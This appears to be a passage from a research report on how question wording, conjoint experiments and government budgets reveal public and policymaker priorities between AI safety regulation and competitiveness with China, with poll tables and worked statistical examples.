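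*AI Crosstabs* (2026) gives the full wording of a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, which promotes stricter oversight of AI. One item described a bill requiring safety tests before release and added that opponents say it would slow innovation and give the government too much control. Among respondents, 71 percent supported the bill and 13 percent opposed it. Another item, on shared international safety standards, included opponents' argument that the standards would slow progress "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". On that item, 55 percent were in support and 26 percent were opposed.

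Change Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democratic and progressive clients, asked 2,299 registered voters in March 2025 whether they wanted stricter AI rules even if these made American companies less competitive globally. In April 2026 it asked 2,702 voters a similar question, this time saying the country might cede its lead to China. Swartz reports that a majority favored stricter rules both times. The 2025 majority held within each party, but for 2026 Swartz claims only that more Republicans favored regulation than opposed it.

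The table lists these results alongside others from the period. The last two columns show support for the more cautious option and for its alternative.

| Poll | Stated cost of caution | Cautious option | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Slower AI development | 86% | 9% |
| Gallup and SCSP, 2025 | Slower AI development | 80% | 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | None, but speed would keep the US ahead of countries like China | about 80% | about 20% |
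| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Slower innovation, more government control | 71% | 13% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Slower progress while China continues, foreign influence | 55% | 26% |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Possibly losing the lead to China | Majority | Minority |
| Politico, September 2026 | Slowing down and possibly falling behind | Split | Split |

Besides their wording, these polls differ in the policies they asked about and in whether they sampled all adults, registered voters or likely voters. Quinnipiac and Politico are useful to compare because both polled in September 2026, after the summer's AI incidents. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 86 percent support for independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63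 percent of Politico's respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet they split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. Fear was widespread in both polls, so a lack of concern can't explain the split. Neither a university nor a news organization has an obvious stake in one answer, though a news organization benefits from a striking one.

The AI Policy Institute's two items are easier to compare because they were put to the same sample. Support for the international standards was 17 points lower than support for the testing bill among Democrats and 23 points lower among Republicans. Naming China probably caused some of the difference, but the second item also mentioned foreign governments' influence over American companies, and some people may dislike international agreements in general.

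*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll that asked people to choose between a careful approach to manage risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Few people would choose to be careless, and the careful option didn't mention any downside, such as falling behind China. A Democratic and a Republican firm ran the poll together, which guards against partisan slant but not against unbalanced options.

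Rating questions add little here because they don't measure how much safety people would trade for a lead in AI. Pew found in June 2026 that 43 percent of adults considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI, and another 34 percent called it somewhat important. Together that is 77 percent, close to Gallup's 79 percent, so the apparent gap between Pew's headline figure and Gallup's comes mostly from which answers each counted. A RAND survey in spring 2025, cited by ArcaMax, found that 37 percent rated US leadership "critical".

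Ratings cast doubt on one explanation for the China effect, that people value beating China more than innovation. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about half of adults rated promoting innovation as highly important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China. The argument about China may instead work because it describes a threat to national security, while "slower innovation" describes only a delayed benefit.

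### How the alternatives move the majority

The same policy can win or lose a poll depending on which alternative the pollster offers. Four poll questions put to Americans in 2026 included some form of halt to developing more powerful AI as an option.

| Poll | Alternative to a halt | Support for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | No regulation | 63% |
| Politico | Continuing because of the potential benefits | 48% |
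| Quinnipiac University Poll | Three others, including slowing down (47%) | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety measures | 21% |

The Politico figures come from *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), which reports that 58 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 wanted a pause, compared with 44 percent of Trump voters. The wording of the polls also varied, since Politico called it a pause and Quinnipiac described stopping until companies' systems could undergo safety evaluation. But the AI Policy Institute described the ban the same way in both of its questions and used the same sample, and support for the ban still fell by 42 points.

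The Institute's questions also show where people who prefer a middle option go when a pollster removes it. When mandatory safety measures were an option, 21 percent chose the ban and 8 percent chose no regulation. When they were not, 63 percent chose the ban and 17 percent chose no regulation. If the people who had rejected the middle option kept their choice, another 42 percent moved to the ban and another 9 percent to no regulation. Most of the 63 percent were therefore people whose first choice was something milder than a ban. The result is good evidence of what they want to avoid, but citing it as support for a ban would misrepresent them.

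The question behind the Institute's most favorable result, 78 to 8 percent for mandatory safety measures over no regulation, gave no argument against regulation, although the Institute claims that its central questions did. The safety option mentioned preventing bioweapons and loss of human control, but no cost to developers or to the country's position. The other option mentioned no benefit of leaving AI unregulated.

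In a June 2026 poll, 69 percent of voters preferred a focus on safety review to a focus on helping American companies develop AI quickly. In the same poll, 71 percent put keeping AI from America's enemies and maintaining its strategic advantage ahead of giving developers freedom to innovate. At least 40 percent therefore chose both safety review and strategic advantage. The less popular option in each question was something close to freedom for AI companies, and the Institute did not ask voters to choose between safety review and strategic advantage.

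Groups with opposite interests can each obtain a poll majority of about 70 percent. TechNet (2025), a trade association of technology companies, asked about 2,000 people to choose between a single national AI policy and 50 states mandating their own, and 71 percent chose the national policy. The AI Policy Institute added a third option, in which states could regulate until Congress acted. Half of its respondents chose that option and 20 percent wanted states to set their own rules, so the Institute reports that 70 percent want states to keep some authority. These results are compatible, since someone can prefer a national law and still want state rules in the meantime. TechNet's figure alone would mislead a legislator deciding whether to block state laws before Congress has written a federal one.

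Defenders of forced choices can reply that policymakers often have no middle option either. In a final vote on a bill, a legislator can vote yes or no but can't rewrite the text, so a two-option question is realistic. Officials drafting the bill can still change it, and the omitted compromise may be what they would recommend. Pollsters should therefore match the options to the respondent's job.

An agreement under which China also slowed down would be another way to avoid the tradeoff, since it could reduce the risk without changing who leads. But few Americans seem to count on one. In an older survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group founded by former House Speaker Newt Gingrich, 74 percent did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI.

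### Whether answers survive an argument

That survey, which dates from mid-2024 or earlier, also tested how stable people's preferences were. At first, 66 percent preferred policies that limited rapid AI development and 19 percent preferred policies that allowed it. After considering the prospect of China becoming the world leader in AI, 50 percent chose limits and 33 percent chose speed, so the lead for limits shrank from 47 points to 17.

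America's New Majority Project gave people an argument about the threat from China, but no matching argument about AI risk, before repeating the question. People who have just read about a threat may also sense which answer the pollster expects. The group published the results with advice on how to use them, noting that the threat from China can soften support for restrictions. Still, limits led by 17 points after people read an argument designed to defeat them.

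People's answers are more likely to shift on subjects they rarely think about. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 percent of registered voters thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. Only about 2 percent did both. A preference for safety over speed therefore doesn't show that either would influence a person's vote, and a candidate with a good argument about China might change many minds.

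The AI Policy Institute argues the opposite, that support for oversight persists whatever the wording. In the eight framings it lists, support ranged from 59 to 78 percent and beat the alternative by at least five to two. The list omits the question on international standards, perhaps because that policy goes beyond federal oversight. That question mentioned China racing ahead without restrictions, and support was lower, at about two to one. A majority still supported the policy, so the Institute is right about the direction of opinion, but its range understates how much wording matters.

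An answer that changes after the respondent hears an argument can still be informative. A legislator will hear the case about China many times before a vote on AI safety, so their answer after hearing both sides is a better guide to the vote than their first reaction. Researchers could ask the question at the start and again after presenting both arguments in random order.

### Wording a fair trade-off

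The results above suggest that a fair question should say how choosing each aim would set back the other. "Slower development" is too weak as the downside of choosing safety, because most Americans already want it and an official may not connect it with China. "Losing the lead to China" is a real loss of competitiveness, but a pollster who uses it should describe the downside of choosing competitiveness just as concretely, such as a higher chance of a serious accident. The question should give the size and probability of both losses, so that respondents do not compare a certain loss with a vague possibility.

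The question should also avoid stating disputed claims as settled. In a questionnaire on AI, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) says that some experts fear powerful AI could become uncontrollable and that others think such concerns are exaggerated. Attributing each claim lets respondents weigh it without having to accept it.

A question for legislators that follows these rules might read:

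"Congress is considering a rule that would require three months of safety tests before companies release their most powerful AI models. Supporters estimate that it would cut the chance of a serious accident in the next five years from 4 to 2 percent. Opponents estimate that Chinese developers would gain three months on American ones. Would you vote for the rule, vote against it, or support a version with one month of testing? Which of the two estimates do you believe?"

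The one-month version gives moderates a real option without letting them claim to want everything, and the last question identifies people who see no conflict between safety and competitiveness. Pollsters should also offer an "unsure" answer, randomize the order of the two estimates, and publish the full text with the result.

If a pollster splits 100 legislators into halves and gives each half a different wording, a gap would have to be nearly 20 percentage points to stand out clearly from chance, which is more than the 16-point difference between the AI Policy Institute's two items. A more practical approach is to test the wording on a large public sample or on former officials first, then use the best version with every legislator. Conjoint experiments go further by randomly varying the costs across the choices each respondent makes.

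## Conjoint experiments

A forced trade-off question attaches one fixed set of costs to a policy, so a pollster has to write a new question for each comparison, such as a six-month delay against a one-month delay, or money against the lead over China. A conjoint experiment varies all of these features at once. Marketing researchers introduced the method in the early 1970s to work out which features make people prefer a product. Political scientists adopted it much later, helped by Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto's *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014), which explained how to estimate each feature's effect without assuming anything about how people decide.

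### A choice between two AI bills

Suppose a researcher wants to know what 100 legislators would give up to get safety tests. The researcher lists the features of a possible AI bill, called attributes, and the values each can take, called levels. A computer then randomly picks one level of each attribute for Bill A and does the same for Bill B.

| Attribute | Possible levels | Bill A | Bill B |
|---|---|---|---|
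| Safety tests before release | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Wait before release | One month or six months | Six months | One month |
| Yearly cost to the government | $50 million or $200 million | $50 million | $200 million |
| US lead over China | Unchanged or three months shorter | Three months shorter | Unchanged |

Each legislator chooses between two bills five times, with a new random pair each time. These attributes allow 16 different bills, but the legislators don't need to see them all. In an experiment on presidential candidates, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto used eight attributes that allowed 186,624 different candidates, and their 311 respondents judged only 3,466. This was enough because the researchers wanted to estimate the effect of each attribute, not of each candidate.

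Real bills that require tests often also bring longer waits and higher costs, so a vote against one doesn't show which feature the legislator disliked. In the experiment, mandatory tests appear equally often with each wait, cost and effect on the lead, so if legislators choose bills with mandatory tests more often, the other features can't be the reason.

The bills list the lead over China separately from the wait because, if they mentioned only the wait, some legislators would assume that a longer one shortens the lead and others would not. But some may not believe that a six-month wait would leave the lead unchanged. Researchers can exclude combinations that make no sense. In a second experiment, on immigration, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto never showed a doctor or research scientist without at least two years of college. But they could then estimate the effect of an occupation only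 among immigrants with enough education to hold it.

A conjoint experiment may also reduce social desirability bias, because a legislator who picks Bill B can attribute the choice to the shorter wait or the lead over China.

### The average marginal component effect

The usual result of a conjoint experiment is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), the average change in the chance that respondents choose a package when one feature changes. For mandatory tests, it is the answer to the following calculation. Fix every other feature of a bill and every feature of its rival. Find the chance that legislators choose the bill with mandatory tests, and subtract the chance that they choose the same bill with voluntary tests. Repeat this for every combination of the other features and average the differences:

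AMCE = Σ w(c) × [P(choose | mandatory, c) − P(choose | voluntary, c)]

Here c is one combination of the other features, including the rival bill's, and w(c) is the weight that combination gets in the average.

Researchers can't do this calculation directly because it would require many answers to every possible pair. But when the computer draws each attribute independently, they can estimate the AMCE by subtracting one average from another. The table below uses invented figures for 100 legislators who each made five choices between two bills, so they saw 1,000 bills and chose 500.

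| Tests | Wait | Bills shown | Bills chosen | Share chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | One month | 250 | 165 | 66% |
| Mandatory | Six months | 250 | 105 | 42% |
| Voluntary | One month | 250 | 135 | 54% |
| Voluntary | Six months | 250 | 95 | 38% |

Legislators chose 270 of the 500 bills with mandatory tests (54 percent) and 230 of the 500 with voluntary tests (46 percent), so the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of mandatory tests is +8 percentage points. They chose 40 percent of the bills with a six-month wait and 60 percent of those with a one-month wait, so the AMCE of the longer wait is −20 points.

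Five extra months of waiting lowered support for a bill by 20 points, or 4 points a month, so mandatory tests are worth about two extra months of waiting to these legislators. This assumes that each extra month lowers support by the same amount, which the researcher could check by adding a three-month level.

The AMCE depends on how the researcher weights the combinations. Mandatory tests add 12 points to a bill with a one-month wait and only 4 points to a bill with a six-month wait. With equal weights, the AMCE is 8 points, but with 90 percent of the weight on bills with a one-month wait, it would be 11.2. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto warn that researchers could choose weights that exaggerate the effect they want to find, and suggest equal weights unless there is a strong reason to use others.

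An attribute's average marginal component effect (AMCE) also depends on the levels the researcher chooses. If the higher cost were $5 billion instead of $200 million, the AMCE of cost would probably be much larger, even though the legislators would be no more concerned about money. A researcher who compares AMCEs to show that delay matters more than cost is therefore partly comparing the chosen levels.

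The design above can't show whether legislators support any of the bills. They have to choose one from each pair, so they choose half of all bills even if they would vote against every one. Many researchers therefore also ask respondents to rate each bill separately.

### Direction and intensity

An AMCE combines the direction of people's preferences with their strength. Suppose 50 of the 100 legislators always choose the bill with mandatory tests when only one bill has them, and the other 50 always choose the bill without them. Testing is all that matters to every legislator, but the two groups cancel out and the AMCE is zero.

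A minority with strong preferences can also outweigh a majority in the AMCE. If mandatory tests make 60 of 100 legislators 10 points more likely to choose a bill and the other 40 30 points less likely, the AMCE is 6 − 12 = −6 points, even though most of the legislators favor the tests.

Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2023), in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*, defend the AMCE as a way of aggregating individual preferences that is "meaningful both theoretically and empirically". Their defense seems right for a sponsor drafting a bill. An AMCE of −6 means that adding mandatory tests would lose the bill about six votes in 100 on average in contests like those in the experiment, and the sponsor needs this estimate regardless of what the majority thinks of tests on their own. However, the AMCE is a poor guide to how much legislators care about an issue.

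Asking people which issue matters most to them is not a good guide to their priorities either. In *A Choice-Based Measure of Issue Importance in the Electorate*, Hanretty, Lauderdale and Vivyan (2020) say that people often name an issue they have read or heard a lot about, and propose inferring importance from choices instead. In January 2018 they surveyed 6,070 British voters. Each voter gave their own position on seven issues drawn from a list of 34, choosing among five policies on each. The voter then chose three times between two imaginary candidates, who held random positions on three of those seven issues.

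Because the researchers knew each voter's own position, they could estimate how much support a candidate lost by moving away from it. They summarized each issue as

χ = Σ Σ πₖ πₘ |ψₖ − ψₘ|

where πₖ is the share of voters who hold position k, and |ψₖ − ψₘ| is how heavily voters penalize a candidate for holding position m instead of k. The result is the average penalty that one voter would attach to the position of another voter picked at random.

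With only two positions, the formula reduces to 2p(1 − p) times the penalty, where p is the share holding the first position. With a penalty of 2, χ is 1 if legislators split evenly on mandatory tests and 0.19 if 95 percent favor them. The term p(1 − p) is the variance whose low value made near-unanimous survey answers uninformative, so issues on which nearly everyone agrees also score low on this measure.

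Hanretty and colleagues ran into this problem with the National Health Service. Voters heavily penalized candidates who would privatize it, but fewer than 5 percent of voters wanted partial or full privatization, and it ranked only 23rd of the 34 issues. The death penalty, which no major party was debating, scored 0.85, about the same as relations with the European Union at 0.84. A low score for "preventing serious harm from AI" would therefore mean that legislators don't disagree about it, though they might still care about it a great deal. The measure would be more useful for questions they disagree on, such as who runs the tests and how long developers have to wait.

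It also needs thousands of respondents. The preprint *Measuring Individual-level Issue Importance with Repeated Binary-choice Questions* proposes asking each person repeatedly which of two issues is more important, then estimating a scale for that person. This might suit a small legislature better, but it again relies on people to judge their own priorities, and they lose nothing by misreporting them.

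### How many policymakers a conjoint experiment needs

For a two-level attribute in a forced choice, the standard error of the AMCE (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 1/√N, where N is the total number of bills respondents see. Each level appears on about N/2 bills, and a yes/no outcome that splits evenly has a variance of 0.25. The average outcome for each level therefore has a variance of 0.25 ÷ (N/2), and the difference between the two averages has a variance of 1/N.

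The national security survey of 2026 had 111 respondents. If each had made five choices between two bills, they would have seen 1,110 bills, and the standard error would have been 3.0 points. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the 5 percent significance level, which requires the effect to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 8.4 points.

| Respondents | Bills shown | Standard error | Smallest effect reliably detected |
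|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 4.5 points | 12.5 points |
| 111 | 1,110 | 3.0 points | 8.4 points |
| 650 (the whole House of Commons) | 6,500 | 1.2 points | 3.5 points |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.0 point | 2.8 points |

With 111 respondents, the experiment would find a statistically significant result only about 38 percent of the time if the true effect were 5 points. A significant estimate would have to be at least 5.9 points, so it would exaggerate the effect.

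Differences between groups are even harder to detect. If the 111 respondents split into two parties of about equal size, the difference between the parties' AMCEs would have a standard error of 6 points, so the researcher could reliably detect only a difference of about 17 points or more. Estimates are also less precise for an attribute with four levels. Each level appears on only a quarter of the bills, so the estimated difference between two levels has a standard error of 4.2 points.

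Asking each respondent for more choices improves precision up to a point. In theory, ten choices each from 111 respondents would lower the standard error to 2.1 points. But one person's choices tend to resemble each other, so ten choices from one legislator give less information than single choices from ten legislators. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto recommend standard errors that account for this similarity. For small samples, they suggest repeatedly resampling whole respondents, which may work better. Busy legislators may also stop reading carefully well before the tenth pair.

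### Safety against innovation in seven countries

The largest conjoint experiment close to this subject surveyed the public. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, whom a polling company recruited in December 2025. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare, and chose one proposal from each pair. The proposals varied in purpose (strengthening "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI"), author (governments or technology firms) and scope (national or international).

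People were 12.5 points more likely to choose a proposal if its purpose was safety rather than innovation. The other two attributes mattered much less. Proposals by technology firms did 2.9 points worse than those by governments, and international rules did 2.9 points better than national ones. The effect of safety was similar for the workplace (12.1 points), policing (11.8) and warfare (13.7), but it differed greatly between countries. The table shows the effect in each country beside the average answer to whether AI requires regulation, a question everyone answered before the experiment.

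| Country | Agreement that AI requires regulation (1 to 7) | Effect of a safety purpose |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | +22.2 points |
| Germany | 5.30 | +21.0 points |
| United States | 5.40 | +16.8 points |
| South Africa | 5.07 | +14.2 points |
| Brazil | 5.28 | +9.3 points |
| India | 4.77 | +3.0 points |
| China | 5.59 | +1.3 points |

Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation but showed the weakest preference for safety over innovation, too weak to distinguish clearly from zero. British respondents gave almost the same average on the agreement question but had the strongest preference for safety. The two publics would have looked much alike on the agreement question alone. Part of the explanation is that Chinese respondents rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to habits in using the scale, and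 a forced choice removes the effect of such habits.

The 1/√N formula can underestimate the standard error, as the Indian result shows. For 2,060 people making nine choices each, the formula predicts about 0.5 points, but the actual figure was 1.6. Few Indians with little education took part, so the researchers had to weight some of them up to 17 times as heavily as the average respondent, which made the estimate depend on a small number of people.

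Respondents also chose the first proposal 55.8 percent of the time, and 39 percent of them failed a demanding attention check. Neither seems to have distorted the main result, because each purpose appeared equally often in both positions and respondents who passed the check had similar or slightly stronger preferences.

A more serious limitation is that the proposals did not mention a delay, a cost or a rival country, so respondents had to work out for themselves what they would lose by putting safety first. Many people may also see protecting the public as the natural purpose of regulation, and find a regulation meant to strengthen innovation odd. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach to AI, with its emphasis on innovation, is out of line with what the public wants. Their results support this as a claim about aims, but do not show how much slower development Americans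 would accept. The polls in the previous section suggest that naming China would lower support for safety.

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, with 6,446 people who had none of these. The effect of a safety purpose was 8.5 points smaller among the elite group. However, the elite respondents were members of the public, not officeholders. Country differences may also explain some of the gap, since 48 percent of Indian respondents had high incomes by their country's standards, compared with 13 percent of Americans, and Indians favored safety only slightly. The result is therefore only a weak reason to doubt that policymakers prefer safety as strongly as the public does.

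### One experiment for officials and the public

Scholten and Zhirkov (2025), in *Public and expert preferences in survey experiments in foreign policy*, gave the same conjoint experiment to 985 American adults and 147 US State Department employees recruited through LinkedIn advertisements. Each person saw six pairs of imaginary countries and said which country in each pair it would be more justified to take military action against. The table shows how much each feature changed a country's chance of being picked, in percentage points.

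| Feature of the country | Public | State Department |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy instead of autocracy | −3.3 | −15.9 |
| US ally | −5.9 | −21.4 |
| High trade with the US | −0.6 | −7.6 |
| Strong military | +4.1 | −2.1 |
| Mainly Christian instead of Muslim | −0.8 | −0.7 |

Both the officials and the public were less willing to attack democracies and allies, but these preferences were about four to five times as strong among the officials. Neither group gave religion any clear weight, and trade clearly mattered only to the officials. A strong military made the public more willing to approve an attack, while its effect on the officials was too small to distinguish from zero.

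Education explains only a little of the gap between officials and the public. Among members of the public with a college degree, the effect of democracy was −5.4 points, still only a third of the effect among officials. Adjusting a public sample to match officials' education would therefore have given the right direction for the effect but badly underestimated its size, much as in the Canadian study of politicians' views on AI and the economy.

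The study's standard errors were close to what the sample-size formula predicts. The 147 officials saw 1,764 country profiles, for which 1/√N gives a standard error of 2.4 points, and the actual figures ranged from 2.2 to 2.5. The experiment still detected three clear effects because the officials' preferences were so strong. A small sample of policymakers may thus be more useful than the formula suggests if they have firm views. Legislators may have weaker views on safety tests for AI models, since few have spent as long thinking about them as State Department employees have spent thinking about allies and trade.

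### The experiment nobody has published

No published conjoint experiment appears to have asked sitting legislators or officials to weigh AI safety against competitiveness. Lundgren and Tallberg's study is the closest in subject, and Scholten and Zhirkov's is the closest in the kind of respondents it surveyed.

*Who, why, and when to regulate AI?*, by Abendroth-Dias, describes 65 interviews with AI experts and government officials, followed by a survey experiment with 1,310 people in the European Union and the United States. Participants across the two parts included policymakers, their advisers, technology regulators, lobbyists, academics and members of the public. In the experiment, each participant read about one type of risk, such as disinformation, job losses or harm to children online, so the experiment was not a conjoint. The descriptions of disinformation and online child safety influenced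 conservatives more than liberals, who supported AI regulation more strongly overall. Campaigners can use this result to choose arguments for different audiences. But participants could support regulation without giving anything up. The main comparisons are between political camps and between Europeans and Americans, so they don't show whether policymakers reacted like everyone else.

*Justifying Privacy Intrusions through AI Policy Trade-offs* (2026), a trial registered in March 2026 by An and Zhu of Peking and Tsinghua universities, tests whether choosing between policies changes how people rate policy goals. Under the plan, 2,000 people rate the importance of traffic efficiency, traffic safety and privacy from 1 to 9. Then 1,800 of them make two choices between AI traffic systems that perform differently on the three goals, while the other 200 read a neutral description. Everyone then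 rates the goals again. If the people who made choices change their ratings more than those who only read, respondents hadn't fully thought through their first ratings. A ceiling effect could hide some of the change. The trial runs until the end of 2026, and its registration does not mention a sample of officials.

The missing experiment would not be especially difficult to run. If 147 officials each made six choices between AI bills like those in the first table, the researcher could reliably detect effects of about 7 points. That would be enough to find a preference for safety as strong as the American public's, but the experiment might miss one modestly weaker than the Brazilian public's.

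### Do hypothetical choices match real ones?

Like other survey answers, choices in a conjoint experiment have no real consequences, so hypothetical bias could affect them too. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, tested this in Switzerland, where some municipalities held referendums until 2003 on whether to grant citizenship to individual immigrants. Before voting by secret ballot, residents received a leaflet listing each applicant's age, sex, education, country of origin and a few other facts, so the researchers could estimate how each fact had affected real votes. In 2014 they recruited 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities and asked them to judge imaginary applicants described by the same facts.

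Each person was randomly assigned to one of five designs. People saw one or two applicants at a time, described either in a table, as in a conjoint experiment, or in a short paragraph. In four of the designs they accepted or rejected each applicant, and in the fifth they had to choose between two. A separate group of students and university staff also took the forced-choice version. The next table compares the effects of the applicants' features in each design with their effects in the referendums.

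| Design | Average error | Largest error | Correlation with predictions from real votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table, accept or reject each | 2 points | 9 points | 0.75 |
| Two applicants in a table, choose one | 4 points | 21 points | 0.58 |
| Two applicants in paragraphs, accept or reject each | 3 points | 15 points | 0.49 |
| One applicant in a table | 5 points | 19 points | 0.49 |
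| One applicant in a paragraph | 4 points | 17 points | 0.44 |
| Students and staff, two applicants in a table, choose one | 7 points | 28 points | 0.23 |

The best design closely matched the referendum results. In the real votes, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands, and the survey found nearly the same penalty. This is impressive because respondents had an obvious reason to hide such discrimination and more than ten years had passed since the last vote.

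The forced choice, the most common design in studies of politics and the one used in both experiments above, did worse than asking people to accept or reject each applicant. Letting legislators support or oppose each of two bills would probably be more accurate, and it would be closer to their work, since they vote on one bill at a time. The poor results for students and staff are a reason not to survey easily recruited groups, such as congressional interns, in place of members.

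Seeing two applicants together also seems to have made respondents pay more attention. When they judged a single applicant described in a paragraph, 72 percent accepted every applicant they saw, compared with 56 percent when they compared two in a table. Accepting everyone shrinks the estimated effect of each applicant attribute toward zero, and the same would happen in a survey of AI bills if legislators supported every bill they were shown.

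Even the best design overestimated overall support. It predicted that voters would reject 21 percent of the real applicants, when they had rejected 37 percent. A conjoint experiment with legislators might similarly show which features would win or lose votes for an AI bill while overestimating the bill's chances of passing.

The Swiss test was also a favorable case. Voters had a leaflet with a short list of facts, and the survey could copy those facts almost exactly. A legislator voting on an AI bill hears from party leaders, companies and constituents, and votes in public. More importantly, supporters and opponents of a real bill would dispute any claim that it will shorten the lead over China by three months. A conjoint experiment can estimate how legislators would vote if they believed the numbers shown, but many votes on AI may depend on which numbers they believe.

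## Budgets as evidence of priorities

Officials make only hypothetical trade-offs in conjoint experiments and points allocations. In a real budget, money spent on testing AI models cannot also be spent on a supercomputer, so spending looks like better evidence of what a government wants than its ministers' statements. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for a preference inferred from actual choices under constraint.

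Paul Samuelson proposed the idea in 1938 so that economists could study consumers without guessing at their thoughts. If a buyer chooses bundle x when they could have afforded bundle y, they reveal that they prefer x to y. At prices p, the condition is

p · x ≥ p · y,

where p · x is the total cost of bundle x. Samuelson also required consistency, in what economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference. A buyer who has revealed a preference for x over y must never choose y when they could afford x.

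Suppose a ministry has $100 million, a testing team costs $2 million a year and a computing cluster costs $10 million. The ministry pays for 10 teams and 8 clusters. It could have afforded 25 teams and 5 clusters, so it has revealed a preference for the first mix over the second. If it chose the second mix the next year, with the same budget and prices, either its priorities would have changed or its choices would be inconsistent. The ministry's spending shows only that it preferred this mix to the others it could have bought. It doesn't show that the ministry cares four times as much about clusters as about testing, even though it spent four times as much on them.

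### Why government budgets are hard to read

The inference requires one chooser, a known set of options and a limit that binds. Governments seldom meet all three conditions.

In the United States, the president requests a budget, Congress writes its own, and the president signs or vetoes the result. For fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, the Trump administration requested $831.9 million for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the government's AI testing center. NIST (2025) described this as a cut of about $628 million. Congress gave the agency $1,847.1 million. According to fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*, the bill passed the House by 397 to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, and the president signed it. The same bill funded the rest of the Commerce Department and many other agencies, so neither the votes nor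 the signature shows what anyone thought of NIST.

The size of the increase is misleading too. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal 2026) shows that NIST's total funding rose by $690.1 million from fiscal 2025 to 2026, but that $663.2 million of the 2026 money was for projects that individual members of Congress requested. Without those projects, the increase was $26.9 million, or 2.3 percent.

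Agencies may spend less than Congress gave them. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that House members asked Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, about "very large discrepancies" between planned and actual spending at the National Science Foundation in 2026. A US program can therefore have three different budget figures in one year (requested, enacted and spent), each reflecting different people's decisions.

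Officials also usually start from last year's figures and argue about changes, and rarely consider every possible way to divide the money. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), for example, explains its 2026/27 budget to Parliament as a list of increases and decreases on the previous year. In October 2025, it planned £60 million a year until 2030 for the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models (DSIT, 2025). According to a footnote, the money would maintain current operations. Ministers decided to keep the institute going, but the figure is little evidence that they compared £60 million with £30 million or £120 million.

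Some AI safety spending does not appear in any budget line for safety. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, has helped test whether AI models could assist with nuclear weapons. Government Executive (2026) reports that the administration requested $32.8 billion for the agency in fiscal 2027, and a few million dollars for testing AI would be too small to notice in that total.

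Even a strict fiscal rule may not force a choice between two small programs. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) forecasts that the British government will meet its rule on day-to-day spending with £15 billion to spare in 2029/30. Doubling the extra £120 million that the same budget gave AISI would have used less than 1 percent of that margin, even if it had all been spent in one year. Limits are tighter within a department. AISI's planned £240 million was 0.4 percent of the £58.5 billion that DSIT had for research over four years.

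Public spending on AI development is a poor measure of how much a government wants that development, because much of the money can come from private companies. Wired-Gov's *New package puts AI at the heart of "national renewal"* (2025) reports that an AI Growth Zone in South Wales would receive about £5 million of public money and was expected to attract £10 billion of investment. University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* lists a pledge of up to £2 billion over five years from the chipmaker AMD and one of about £1.7 billion from the computing company Nebius. A government can help such companies a lot by speeding up planning decisions and grid connections, which costs the treasury little.

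A government can require companies to pay for safety tests, so its budget can understate the priority it gives to AI safety. The European Union's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks at their own expense. EU spending on safety testing is therefore not comparable with that of governments that run the tests themselves, and low EU spending would be weak evidence that safety is a low priority.

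### One budget, several verdicts

Suppose a government raises its AI safety funding from $10 million to $30 million and its funding for computing capacity from $500 million to $700 million. Someone could argue that safety is the priority because its funding tripled while computing's grew by 40%, or that computing is the priority because its increase is ten times as large in dollars.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | What an advocate could claim |
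|---|---|---|---|
| Safety's share of the total | 10 ÷ 510, then 30 ÷ 730 | 2.0%, then 4.1% | Safety's share has doubled |
| Growth | 20 ÷ 10 against 200 ÷ 500 | 200% against 40% | Safety is growing five times as fast |
| Safety's share of new money | 20 ÷ 220 | 9% | Compute took 91 cents of every new dollar |
| Gap between the two | 500 − 10, then 700 − 30 | $490m, then $670m | Safety has fallen further behind |

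Growth rates overstate the priority given to small programs, since a rise from $1 million to $3 million is also 200 percent. The dollar gap between safety and compute funding understates it, because the gap would have widened even if safety funding had grown by 600 percent, to $70 million, which is 15 times the growth rate of compute funding.

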